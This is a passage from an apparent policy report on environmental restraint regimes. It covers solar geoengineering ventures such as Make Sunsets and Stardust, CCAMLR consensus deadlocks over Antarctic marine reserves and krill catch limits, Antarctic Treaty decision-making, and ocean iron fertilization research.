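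That February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three Swedish environmental groups demanded that the researchers cancel the flight. They objected that nobody had consulted them, and that the experiment would advance a technology too dangerous to use. At the end of March the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. An advisory committee that Harvard had set up recommended waiting until the team had talked to people in Sweden. Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024, after years of controversy over governance and consent (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

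Paragraph 8(w), the biodiversity convention's call for restraint, cannot sensibly be read to cover this flight, because a balloon that releases no particles cannot affect biodiversity in the way the Parties had in mind. Local opposition stopped the flight, helped by a contractor that had other customers and little reason to take on a controversy.

In 2024, a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The city halted the work, and the council then refused to let it resume, although the city's own consultants had found no significant health risk. The scientists had told few residents in advance, which made their assurances harder to accept.

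In April 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of Make Sunsets, launched two weather balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California without asking anyone's permission. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The balloons had no monitoring equipment, so Iseman could not tell whether they reached the stratosphere. The company then began selling "cooling credits", at first for $10 a gram, on the theory that a gram of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere cancels the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

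Even if the gram has that effect, the credit is a poor substitute for cutting emissions. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the customer would have to keep buying credits.

The flights became public in December 2022. Within weeks Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, because Make Sunsets had given no notice and obtained no consent from the government or nearby communities. The ministry also cited the biodiversity convention's 2010 moratorium. This is one of the few known cases of a government using the moratorium to justify action against a particular project. Mexico gave few details of how it would enforce the ban, but the company suspended its Mexican flights.

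In February 2023 the company launched balloons near Reno, Nevada, instead. The United States is not a party to the biodiversity convention, and its federal law on weather modification mainly requires operators to report what they do. Mexico could stop launches on its own territory, but the company could move to any country that would not stop it.

The EPA opened an inquiry into Make Sunsets in April 2025, demanding information including where the company got its sulphur dioxide and whether it had contacted air-quality regulators. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, accused the company of polluting the air. The charge is weak in terms of quantity, since American power stations, factories and other sources emit more than a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The inquiry had not closed the business by September 2026, when Young described it as still launching balloons and selling credits. A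 shortage of money might close it, since it had enough cash for 13 months in December 2026, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*.

### Stardust's plan to sell to governments

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in 2023, and it had raised $75 million by late 2025. Of that, $60 million came from its second funding round, which *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) describes as the largest ever for a company trying to cool the Earth with particles. Its investors include Lowercarbon Capital, a climate fund, and Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. Stardust wants governments to pay it to make, spread and monitor the particles.

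For most of its existence Stardust kept its particles secret and required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying them. In May 2026 it disclosed that they are spheres of amorphous silica half a micron across. A second version has a calcium carbonate core and should block more sunlight. Aircraft would release the particles about 18 kilometres up. Stardust presents both versions as safer than sulphates, and the silica is a different form from the crystalline dust that damages miners' lungs. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Stardust published this information in six papers posted online before peer review.

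The company has apparently tested very little outdoors. It told SRM360, a website that tracks research on reflecting sunlight, that its early outdoor work consisted of equipment checks with ordinary materials such as the white smoke used at air shows. It planned a further test for April 2026, in which a modified jet would fly through the stratosphere, draw in outside air and mix it with the company's particles inside the plane. This would have released essentially nothing, so it would probably have met even the biodiversity convention's condition of a "controlled setting". But the company has no current plans for outdoor tests, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. No government or treaty body is known to have ordered it to drop the flight.

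Stardust says it will not deploy the particles until governments authorise it, as Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* reported. This promise is credible because governments are its only plausible customers and it could not spread millions of tonnes of particles in secret. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could both stop such a project.

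The greater worry is what Stardust might do to persuade governments. In a 2023 investor presentation, it envisaged full deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, although it says this no longer reflects its thinking. It has hired the lobbying firm Holland & Knight in Washington. In *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, Temple reports that the climate economist Gernot Wagner thinks investors' expectations could "drive the timelines". A company in this position has a financial reason to play down the risks and present a decision as urgent, even if it never releases particles without permission.

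In April 2026 Stardust published 14 pages of safety guidelines for the field. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, describes them as an effort to ease concerns about commercial interests. Shuchi Talati, who runs a nonprofit that tries to bring poorer countries into these debates, objected that the company cannot write its own standards and then certify that it meets them. Talati's group is working with the American Geophysical Union and others on alternative standards, which would be more independent but also voluntary.

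The international agreements apply to Stardust only indirectly. The company has its headquarters near Tel Aviv, and Israel is a Party to the biodiversity convention, so paragraph 8(w) invites the Israeli government to consider restraining it. But Stardust is registered in Delaware and could presumably move its remaining work to the United States if Israel took up the invitation.

### No agreement in Nairobi

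The UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, was the obvious place to agree on something clearer. The Swiss proposal that failed at the assembly's Nairobi meeting in February 2024 would have set up an expert group to examine the risks and possible benefits of solar geoengineering. African governments, supported by Pacific and Latin American states, feared that such a group would make the technology look respectable. African environment ministers had called in 2023 for a global mechanism to ensure that nobody uses it. They wanted the resolution to reflect this, but other governments, including the United States, would not accept it.

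Switzerland reduced its proposal to little more than a collection of existing research, but still could not get consensus and withdrew it. Both sides could accept this result, because the African group kept the biodiversity convention's call for restraint without any new process that might weaken it, and the United States avoided a commitment against future use. Governments that only wanted better information did not get it.

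The assembly met again in December 2025 but adopted no resolution on solar geoengineering. In May 2026, a working paper by UN Environment Programme staff favoured continued research under global oversight, but it did not settle the disagreement among governments.

### Non-use or careful research

Outside the treaty meetings, a group of academics launched a campaign in January 2022 for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. They asked governments to commit not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for it, deploy it, or support it in international organisations. Hundreds of researchers signed their appeal.

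The campaigners argue that no existing institution could decide fairly how much to cool the planet. Some regions would gain and others would lose rainfall or harvests, and the most powerful states would probably set the temperature. They argue that more research does not solve this problem, because someone would still control the temperature even with better particles. Like Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues, they also worry about delayed emission cuts and a sudden rebound in warming.

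Stardust's success in raising money strengthened the campaigners' case. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues noted that advocates of the technology were dismayed by the investment and asked, "But why are they surprised?" They seem to mean that years of research helped create a market. This may be partly true, but investors were also responding to rising temperatures and the failure to cut emissions, and a research ban would not have changed either.

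More than 100 climate scientists took the opposite view in a 2023 open letter, which supported research, including small outdoor experiments. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, in Physics Today, points out that such experiments can release about a kilogram of material, far less than an ordinary plane flight emits. These scientists fear that a vague ban mostly stops the people who ask permission. Universities announce their plans and appoint advisory committees, which gives opponents time to organise, while a company can launch balloons from a field and finish before anyone hears about it.

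Events since 2021 partly support them. Harvard's team spent years on consultation and oversight and released no particles, while Iseman released sulphur dioxide without oversight, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

But Swedish opponents stopped Harvard over a lack of consultation, not because a ban was vague, and a clearer treaty would not necessarily have satisfied them. Careless operators have also done almost no physical harm so far, because a few grams of sulphur dioxide cannot affect the climate. The argument that bans deter everyone except careless operators would be much stronger if a private balloon company could grow into a planetary programme without a government's help.

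American politics is better evidence for the researchers' fear. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 banned the release of substances to alter the weather or sunlight, with support from people who believe that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. The bans make no useful distinction between a university releasing a kilogram and a company operating a fleet. Hannah Safford, a former White House adviser, told Hiar that banning research without governing the technology "leaves the door wide open for other countries, companies, and individuals". Carbon180's *Scaling CDR in the Ocean* (2026) makes a similar argument about ocean work, warning that without American policy and investment "both science and the market move offshore". Carbon180 campaigns for carbon removal, so it has a reason to emphasise this risk, but Make Sunsets' move from Mexico to Nevada shows that a small operator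 can relocate easily.

Under the non-use agreement, ending public funding would hurt universities most and would not affect Stardust's private money. Refusing patents would do more to discourage Stardust, which is seeking them as a central part of its business. A government that mainly fears commercial pressure could therefore refuse patents and still pay for public research. Britain is funding research through a £56.8 million programme that includes a few small outdoor experiments for questions that researchers cannot answer with models.

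By late 2026 research was becoming more acceptable. In October more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, but they remained divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). On 3 December Kushnir, who co-wrote one of Stardust's papers, argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help to build the measuring tools that any decision about using the technology would require.

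Better measurement would help even a government that wanted to enforce a ban, because it would make a secret release easier to detect. But it would not settle the dispute over small experiments. Supporters of research judge each experiment by its own effects, which are tiny, while the non-use campaign objects to every experiment as a step towards deployment, however small the release.

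## Consensus against new protection in Antarctica, 2012 to 2026

Nobody has mined Antarctica or deployed solar geoengineering, so governments could restrain both without shutting down an existing business. But Antarctic fishing was already a business when governments tried to close parts of the sea to it, and the states that fished there took part in the decision.

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates this fishing under a 1980 convention. Its 27 members (26 states and the European Union) meet each October in Hobart, Australia. The convention's aim is conservation, which it defines to include "rational use" of the sea's resources. Fishing states can therefore argue that a rule against fishing needs as much justification as the fishing itself.

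CCAMLR decides all matters of substance by consensus, as Bloom explains. Krill ships may fish within agreed catch limits anywhere the members have not closed, so a state that wants to keep an area open can do so by objecting to its closure.

### How the Ross Sea reserve passed

In 2009 CCAMLR committed to a network of marine reserves and created the first, covering about 95,000 square kilometres near the South Orkney Islands. The United States and New Zealand then proposed a far larger one in the Ross Sea, where ships catch toothfish, a valuable fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. The members failed to agree on it in 2012. At a special meeting in Germany in July 2013, Russia questioned whether CCAMLR had the legal power to create reserves. China dropped its opposition in 2015, and Russia dropped its own in October 2016.

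The sponsors made large concessions. By late 2013 they had cut the proposed area from about 2.3 million square kilometres to about 1.3 million. They later added a zone in which ships could catch krill for research, which helped to win China over and brought the total to 1.55 million. Figures of about 2 million include the sea under the floating ice shelf. Fishing is banned in only 72% of the reserve, and another zone allows limited toothfish fishing for research. The reserve did not reduce the region's total toothfish catch, because ships could take their share outside the closed waters.

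The sponsors also accepted an expiry date. The reserve took effect in December 2017 and will last 35 years (Hong, 2025, *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates*). It will lapse in 2052 unless the members agree by consensus to keep it. Any one member could therefore end the reserve by objecting, whereas no state can end the mining ban that way.

Bloom, who led the American delegation, attributes the agreement to five years of persistent diplomacy, including expert visits to other capitals and contacts between ministers. The concessions probably mattered at least as much. The members reached the agreement while the United States and Russia were in conflict over Ukraine and Syria, so bad relations between members do not always prevent a deal.

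### Ten years without another reserve

According to EU Reporter, the European Union's fisheries commissioner hoped in 2016 that the agreement would make it easier to create reserves in the Weddell Sea and off East Antarctica. CCAMLR has created neither, nor has it agreed on a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, which Argentina and Chile first proposed in 2018. CCAMLR's *Summary of Outcomes* (2025) records that members reaffirmed their commitment to a network of reserves in 2021 and held a special meeting on reserves in Santiago in June 2023. That meeting ended without a plan for adopting them.

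The two existing reserves cover 6% of the Southern Ocean, and reserves that states have declared in their own waters cover another 7%, according to For the Ocean's *Antarctic ecosystems on the line* (2025). Four pending proposals would add 13%.

Russia and China have blocked these proposals, and did so again in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Hong finds that their reasons differ somewhat. China usually cites gaps in the data, the difficulty of monitoring and the fairness of the burden on fishing states. Russia also cites scientific uncertainty but more often argues that reserves threaten its rights and its future access to resources.

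Members also disagree about which proposals have to meet the higher standard of proof. According to CCAMLR's record of its 2025 meeting, China complained that many members demanded less evidence for reserves than for changes to krill fishing, while Belgium complained that some members did the opposite. The convention does not settle this, but in practice the consensus rule lets any government that is not satisfied with the evidence for a reserve stop it.

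One member also prevented an outside review of CCAMLR's performance in 2025. The European Union had offered to pay for the review and had dropped campaigners and fishing experts from the proposed panel to meet objections.

The October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve. Argentina and Chile pressed their Peninsula proposal with support from Brazil and Uruguay, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). China proposed its own reserve in a sea with a Soviet name. *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) also describes a Chinese bid to rewrite the conservation rules that resembles changes Russia had sought.

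China's proposal could be an attempt to set a weaker standard for reserves, or a sign that China now accepts them. Either way, China now wants something that any other member can block, which gives the other members more leverage. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), a release from the campaign group Antarctica2030, reports that key members agreed to meet before the 2027 session to negotiate on the Peninsula reserve and new krill rules. The campaign calls this a crack in the deadlock, but the members had also come close to agreement in 2024.

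### Krill: one limit lapsed and another held

Krill are small, shrimp-like crustaceans that feed Antarctica's penguins, seals and whales. Companies turn them into pet food, dietary supplements and feed for farmed fish. Nearly all the fishing takes place in the south-west Atlantic, where two rules limited the catch until 2024.

The first rule, from the early 1990s, stops fishing once ships have caught 620,000 tonnes in a season. CCAMLR calls this figure a trigger because members could allow up to about 5.6 million tonnes once they agreed how to divide a larger catch among smaller areas. They have never agreed, so the lower limit remains.

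The trigger is only about 1% of the krill that a 2019 survey estimated in these waters, so the fishery poses little threat to the stock as a whole. The greater danger is local, because penguins raising chicks have to feed close to their colonies and could run short of food if ships concentrate in the same waters.

The second rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, therefore spread the catch over four areas. Ships could take no more than 25% of the trigger, or 155,000 tonnes, around the Antarctic Peninsula. The limits were 45% in each of two other areas and 15% in the fourth. These shares added up to 130%, which left companies some choice of where to fish. Unlike the trigger, this rule had an end date, so the members had to keep renewing it.

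In July 2024 South Korea hosted a symposium on combining new krill rules with the Peninsula reserve. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-third meeting of the Commission* (2024), most members were ready that October to accept a package. It would extend the old rule for a year while governments and companies prepared, then test larger catch limits for three years, but only if the members also agreed on a reserve. They still had to agree on how to monitor the fishing.

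China supported a three-year trial but saw no scientific reason to delay larger catches until there was a reserve. Russia rejected the science behind the package and objected to dealing with fishing and the reserve together. When the package failed, the chair proposed extending the old rule by itself for one year. There was no consensus for that either, so the rule lapsed. In *The krill crisis*, Walters (2026) attributes the lapse to China and Russia.

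Neither country had to argue for abolishing the rule. China called the rule's expiry "a natural outcome of its text". Both pointed out that the 620,000-tonne trigger remained, and China argued that this was enough precaution. The majority replied that ships could now catch all 620,000 tonnes in one area. Even the krill companies' association, whose members had voluntarily stayed out of some waters near penguin colonies, called the lapse undesirable.

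The majority also contributed to this result. They could have accepted China's suggestion to allow larger, carefully distributed catches and leave the reserve for later, but they would then have lost their main means of persuading China to accept the reserve. Holding out was risky, because a failure to agree left China's ships freer than before.

In 2024–25, the first season after the rule lapsed, about 58% of the krill catch came from around the Peninsula, CCAMLR reported. That is roughly 360,000 tonnes, more than twice what the rule would have allowed there. The scientists noted that sea ice and the patchy distribution of krill may also have affected where ships fished.

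The fleet first reached the trigger in July 2025, and the fishery closed early, according to Fish Focus' *CCAMLR 44th Annual Session* (2025). The final catch exceeded the limit by 4,917 tonnes, less than 1%. In 2026 the fleet reached the trigger on 12 August, and Walters reports that the fishery closed more than three months before the season was due to end.

The overall limit therefore held. Companies stopped fishing even though they had ships in place and buyers for the krill, which is stronger evidence of restraint than the absence of Antarctic mines. But without the second rule, the limit also encourages each company to fish the best waters quickly, before the others use up the shared allowance.

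Norway and the United Kingdom each proposed a replacement for the lapsed rule in 2025, but the members adopted neither. Norway has the largest krill fleet. Its only operator, Aker QRILL, took 52% of the catch that year, according to *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026). Norway and China were both promoting a system that would combine larger catches with a reserve. But the October 2026 meeting ended without new krill rules, and conservation groups called on shoppers and retailers to boycott krill products, according to *Growing Movement Boycotts Krill Products as CCAMLR Fails to Protect Antarctic Ecosystems* (Karim, 2026).

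| CCAMLR rule | End date | If the members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Krill trigger of 620,000 tonnes | None | The limit stays |
| Krill catch spread over four areas | 2024 | The rule lapsed |
| Ross Sea reserve | 2052 | The reserve will lapse |
| Proposed new reserves | Not yet adopted | Fishing continues under existing rules |

### Toothfish and the Palmer

CCAMLR's members sometimes dispute which rules apply when they fail to agree. In 2021 Russia refused to approve the usual catch limit for toothfish around South Georgia, which Britain governs and Argentina claims. Britain licensed ships to fish there anyway, and they fished in 2022, 2023 and 2024 without an agreed CCAMLR measure. Britain held that without an agreed limit it was free to manage the fishery, but the United States treated the fishing as contrary to CCAMLR's rules and refused imports of the catch.

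Consensus also makes it hard to punish a ship whose government is a member. In January 2020 a New Zealand air force patrol photographed the Russian ship Palmer in a part of the Ross Sea that was closed to fishing. New Zealand wanted CCAMLR to add the Palmer to its list of vessels that have fished illegally. Members use this list to deny ships licences and port services. Russia produced tracking data that placed the Palmer hundreds of miles away, and blocked the listing.

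Russia was the ship's flag state and also helped judge the evidence against it. CCAMLR has no rule requiring a member to stand aside in such a case. New Zealand found the ship and published the evidence but could not get the commission to act on it. According to Bloom, the United States responded under its own fisheries law by formally identifying Russia as a country whose vessels had fished illegally. This can lead to trade and port restrictions, but only by the United States.

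### Emperor penguins and the limits of the treaty

Countries at the annual Antarctic Treaty meetings have also failed to agree on special protection for emperor penguins, which breed on sea ice that is becoming less reliable as the climate warms. Supporters proposed making the emperor a Specially Protected Species in 2022 and have tried again at every meeting since. China blocked the proposal at first and again in 2024. In April 2026 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species up two categories to "Endangered", but countries at the Hiroshima meeting the following month still did not agree to the proposal.

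The objectors mainly argue that the treaty system has no power over the greenhouse gases that threaten the penguins. Jiliang Chen, a lecturer in Antarctic law writing for the Lowy Institute (2026), replies that the proposal would reduce other pressures through limits on access to colonies and a plan for more protected areas. This could give some colonies a better chance of surviving warming.

Chen's argument is convincing, because a government can keep aircraft and visitors away from breeding birds even if it cannot stop climate change. But the objection identifies a real limit. *The limits of Antarctic conservation governance* (Carter, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 climate-related decisions by the treaty meetings since 1989, none of them binding. The United States shares responsibility for this weakness with China and Russia. Bloom recalls that American objections during Donald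 Trump's first presidency were enough to weaken references to climate change.

Supporters can carry out much of the penguin plan without consensus. Chen suggests that they share information and start designing protected areas. The United States has already listed the emperor penguin under its own law. But such steps bind only the states that take them, and a new protected area would still need everyone's consent.

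### Canada, Belarus and Türkiye

The Hiroshima meeting also failed to admit Canada, Belarus and Türkiye as Consultative Parties. Ferrada describes how the war in Ukraine had already linked the applications of Belarus, made in 2019, and Canada, made in 2021. Belarus's support for Russia counted against it, while Russia and China questioned Canada's science, so each side could retaliate for the rejection of its preferred applicant by blocking the other's.

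Some objections concerned the applicants' research programmes rather than politics. At Hiroshima, some parties doubted whether other scientists could easily find and use Belarus's research, and noted that Belarus worked little with countries other than Russia. Russia questioned whether Canada, which has no Antarctic station, had a fully developed national programme. But the treaty does not require a station, so lacking one should not disqualify an applicant.

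In 2024 the meeting's official report gave "current political circumstances" as a reason for not agreeing on Belarus. Ferrada considers this the first open acknowledgement of such a reason in the official record. In 2022 the parties had failed to agree on a final report because they could not settle how to record statements about the invasion. Diplomats from Argentina and Britain had kept Antarctic business largely separate from the Falklands War in 1982, so these disputes suggest that the system has become less insulated from outside conflicts.

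The parties are expected to reconsider the applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye in 2027, when they are also due to consider Colombia's. Parties that want faster decisions have a mixed interest in admitting these countries, since each would gain a veto.

### From binding rules to advice

The prominent cases of penguins and applicants could give a misleading impression of the treaty meetings' wider work. Gardiner, Gilbert and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision‐making*, therefore counted the meetings' formal outputs between 1961 and 2022, and found 725 from 44 meetings. Until 1995 the parties adopted only "recommendations", 204 in all. They then split their outputs into three categories, and by 2022 had adopted 240 binding measures, 163 non-binding resolutions and 118 administrative decisions.

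Only six of the 240 measures dealt with anything other than protected areas and historic sites. Three of those six were still not in force: measures on tourism from 2004 and 2009, and the 2005 rules on environmental emergencies. Between 2010 and 2022, the parties adopted no binding measure on anything other than protected areas and historic sites. Of the remaining 234 measures, 214 were routine updates to the management plans of existing protected areas. The total is also inflated because the parties began adopting a separate measure for each plan in 2008.

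Gardiner and colleagues also measured the range of subjects, using an index common in ecology:

D = 1 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of documents, nᵢ is the number on subject i, and D is the chance that two documents picked at random deal with different subjects. If a meeting adopted eight measures on protected areas, one on tourism and one on liability, D would be 1 − 56/90, or about 0.38. If all ten were on protected areas, D would be zero. The index stayed high for the papers that governments brought to the meetings, but fell to zero for binding measures. Governments were still discussing many problems, but had stopped adopting binding rules on most of them.

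Measures on protected areas take effect automatically after 90 days instead of waiting for every government's approval. A 1989 recommendation on environmental monitoring, which needed that approval, took 30 years to come into force. In 2002 Britain proposed automatic approval for all measures, but the parties did not reach consensus.

The consequences are clearest in tourism. Since 1995 the parties have adopted more than 30 resolutions on it but only two binding measures. Both are among the three measures that are not in force. Visitor numbers passed 100,000 in 2023, according to *Shift in Antarctic decision-making concerns researchers* (2024), a release from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Gardiner, quoted in the release, blames the growing number of parties, each with a veto. In 2023 the parties did agree to start work on a broader framework for tourism.

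The study counts decisions, so it cannot show whether Antarctica is worse protected as a result. Tour companies, for example, may follow a resolution as closely as a binding rule. Gardiner and colleagues also left out special meetings, where the parties adopted their most important agreements, including the 1991 ban on mining. The environmental protocol that contains the ban also set binding rules on waste, pollution and wildlife, so governments may have needed fewer new ones afterwards. This could explain part of the decline, but not the lack of rules on tourism, which the parties have repeatedly identified as necessary and failed to bring into force.

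Carter and colleagues, who include two of Gardiner's co-authors, offer a less pessimistic interpretation. They used software to sort 85,096 scientific abstracts and 5,924 meeting papers by subject. Discussion of threats from within Antarctica tended to grow for years, then decline after governments adopted rules. Mining, for example, peaked at about 6% of the discussion around 1981, a decade before the ban. They suggest that recent difficulties may reflect the slow pace of Antarctic decisions rather than a permanent decline.

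This is possible, but Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a decline in discussion can also mean that governments have given up. Their study leaves out CCAMLR, where the deadlock is most obvious.

### Would voting work better?

Carter and colleagues mention proposals to replace consensus with majority voting, and other critics have suggested that a measure should pass if only one state objects. Russia and China are usually the only members that block reserves, so a two-thirds vote of CCAMLR's 27 members would probably have created several by now. Such a vote could also have kept the rule that spread the krill catch. Allowing a single objection would have achieved less, as Bloom points out, because two countries regularly object.

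Bloom opposes changing the rule. Governments that disagree about territory and security stay in the system partly because it cannot adopt rules against their will. If they started losing votes, they might also question older commitments. Members are more likely to carry out a decision that nobody opposed. The veto also helps conservation, because the United States, which does not fish in the Southern Ocean, can refuse a larger catch unless fishing states accept more protection.

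The last point is well supported, because the krill trigger has survived for more than thirty years partly because states have not agreed on a higher one. A majority that can create a reserve can also raise a catch limit, and today's majority for conservation may not last. The mining ban is less exposed, since Article 25 of the Protocol governs how it can be amended and a new voting rule at the annual meeting would not change that. Bloom's concern is instead that a state that had lost enough votes might leave or ignore the ban.

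That threat is hard to judge. A state that left CCAMLR would lose its influence over the rules and could find it harder to sell toothfish, because importing countries require the commission's catch documents. Russia might therefore stay even if it were outvoted. But China and the United States also value the veto, and losing any of these three would greatly weaken the system.

Voting might also change less than its supporters hope. CCAMLR's convention lets a member exempt itself from a measure within 90 days of being notified. If the others had outvoted Russia and China on a Peninsula reserve, both could have opted out and kept fishing there. The reserve would still have bound Norway, which takes about half the krill catch, but Norway would then have had a strong reason to opt out too.

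Bloom prefers more diplomacy of the kind that produced the Ross Sea reserve. At the 2024 treaty meeting, Australia argued that the right to withhold consensus carries a duty to look for common ground. There is some legal support for this, but no one can force a government to make a serious effort. Bloom also suggests that willing states could jointly pledge not to fish in certain waters, which would not require Russia's or China's consent. But as long as all krill ships share one catch limit, other fleets could take whatever those states left.

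## Why restraint held where it did

Krill fishers stopped at their catch limit in 2025 and 2026, although they could have sold more. None of the moratoria on mining, fertilization or geoengineering has faced a comparable test. The table compares the moratoria on whether anyone carried out the activity at scale, whether the rule stopped anyone who tried, and whether the rule has kept its force. It also includes the krill limit, which is a cap rather than a moratorium, for contrast.

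| Restraint | Activity at scale? | Did the rule stop an attempt? | Has it kept its force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Antarctic mining | No known mine or oil well | Nobody tried to mine; Russian seabed surveys went on | Text intact; governments dispute what counts as research |
| Halt on ocean fertilization | No; the largest known release held about 20 tonnes of soluble iron | Germany paused LOHAFEX, then allowed it; the Haida release went ahead | Binding version not in force; newer methods fall outside it |
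| Call for restraint on geoengineering | No | Mexico cited it against Make Sunsets, which moved to Nevada | Reaffirmed in 2024, still not binding |
| Krill limit of 620,000 tonnes | Yes, up to the limit | The fleet stopped in 2025 and 2026 | Yes, but the rule that spread the catch lapsed |

In the krill fishery, people wanted to go further, were able to, and stopped. The "no" in the first column of the other three rows has five plausible explanations, and each leads to a different prediction about where restraint should fail.

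### Little to gain

Restraint may have held because the activities were unprofitable, in which case it should fail once they become profitable. Oil companies had cheaper places to drill than Antarctica, and Planktos ran out of money before it released any iron. Antarctic fishing is profitable, and governments have not agreed on a new marine reserve there since 2016.

Deep-sea mining, which none of these three systems governs, is a useful comparison. Dozens of governments have called for a moratorium or a pause, and the international authority that licenses mining beyond national waters has not finished its rules. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, finalized a rule that speeds up permits and lets companies mine beyond American jurisdiction (van Deelen, 2026, *Trump Administration to Speed Up Permitting for Deep Sea Mining*). The American government expected a gain and went ahead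 despite the objections, but it did not break a promise, because it had never joined the treaty that created the authority.

Ocean fertilization may also become more tempting if the price of carbon credits rises. In *Next steps for assessing ocean iron fertilization for marine carbon dioxide removal* (2024), Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues modelled a release in the north-east Pacific on the scale that Planktos had planned, 100 tonnes of iron over 10,000 square kilometres. Carbon equivalent to 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide sank past 200 metres in the model. Credits for all of it would bring in $1 million to $2 million at $10 a tonne, and $10 million to $20 million at $100 a tonne. A seller could honestly claim credits for only part of this carbon, because carbon in that region has to sink to about 500 metres to stay out of the air for a century.

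Buesseler, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, think iron fertilization could cost less than $100 a tonne, and conclude that the barrier to deployment, "with or without good science, is low". They are seeking support for their own trials, so they have a reason to stress that companies might act first. If their estimate is right, though, low profits will not deter companies for much longer.

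Low profit explains only part of this restraint. Krill companies obeyed a limit that reduced their sales. The Haida corporation spread its iron because its backers believed carbon credits would repay the village, although realistically they could not have. A government would use solar geoengineering to get cooler summers, not revenue, so the lack of a market cannot explain why none has tried it.

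### Governments that control ships and money

A treaty meeting can only ask for restraint, but a government can hold a ship in port, refuse a permit or withdraw funding. If restraint depends on these powers, similar projects should fare differently under different governments, and they did. Germany halted LOHAFEX, then allowed it to proceed. Iceland accepted Running Tide's wood chips as research, though another government might have called them waste. Canada warned the Haida corporation but did not stop its boat.

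The plans for new iron trials are better evidence, because they show scientists changing their behaviour in advance. Neither the London resolutions nor the Protocol binds the United States, but Buesseler and colleagues intend to meet the London criteria for legitimate research, apply for an American permit and forgo income from carbon credits. They point out that the United States has never used its ocean dumping law to permit a release of this kind on the high seas, so even a willing regulator would have no precedent to follow.

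National control explains how governments stopped projects better than it explains why they chose to. The treaty decisions gave officials a reason to use powers they already had. Mexico cited the biodiversity convention's decision when it acted against Make Sunsets, and Germany's Environment Ministry feared for the country's reputation.

This kind of enforcement also fails when the government itself is acting. The Russian government, for example, is unlikely to stop surveys by its own state company. The new treaty on the high seas may help a little. According to *Pollution or protection?*, an article on marine carbon removal, the treaty sets a stricter duty to assess activities that may cause substantial pollution. But each government still assesses the activities it controls.

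### Exposure and reputation

Campaigners can expose a project without having legal power over it, and they can often act sooner than a government. If exposure is what restrains people, it should work only on those who depend on their reputation.

*Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (2018), by Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, reports that no other marine research institution would take on a new iron fertilization experiment "due to the fear of negative publicity". The LOHAFEX team was still defending its experiment in its scientific papers. *Response of bacterioplankton to iron fertilization of the Southern Ocean, Antarctica*, a study of bacteria in the fertilized patch, has an ethics statement that defends the experiment under two treaties, which is rare in such studies. It says that the experiment accorded with both the London and the Bonn decisions of 2008, and that melting icebergs can leave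 a much larger trail of iron.

Buesseler told Mongabay in *Is ocean iron fertilization back from the dead* (2023) that the team did not want to be "lumped in the same category as the pirates". In September 2026 an international coalition of iron researchers adopted shared principles, including transparency and common standards, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026). These steps are sensible for any field, but one would also expect them from scientists trying to repair a bad reputation.

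Publicity did not have the same effect on others. Make Sunsets sells credits to the public, so it can benefit from the attention. Russia's survey ship kept working after protests in Cape Town, although it became harder to track. Newspapers exposed the Haida iron release only after it had happened.

Exposure therefore tends to restrain the most careful people. Yoon and colleagues worry that if scientists stay away, others will be encouraged to run illegal experiments, as happened with the Haida release off Canada in 2012. But the absence of scientists probably doesn't explain that release, since Russ George was already spreading iron from a yacht in 2002, when scientists were running experiments regularly.

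### Legal doubt and the missing experiments

An unclear rule may deter people it was never meant to stop. If this happened with ocean fertilization, permitted research should have declined along with commercial plans, starting with the first objections at the treaty meetings in 2007.

Yoon and colleagues count 13 iron experiments in the open ocean, the first in 1993 and the last, LOHAFEX, in 2009. One was in the subtropical Atlantic, where nitrate is scarce too. Leaving it out gives 11 experiments by the end of 2004 instead of 12. *Ocean Fertilisation*, from the campaign website Geoengineering Monitor, counts at least 16 fertilization experiments, probably because it includes commercial releases or other nutrients. The table uses Yoon and colleagues' count. Its last column shows how many experiments there would have been if scientists had kept up the 1993 to 2004 average of one a year.

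| Period | Treaty decisions on fertilization | Research experiments | Expected at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2004 | None | 12 | 12 |
| January 2005–May 2007 | None | 0 | 2.4 |
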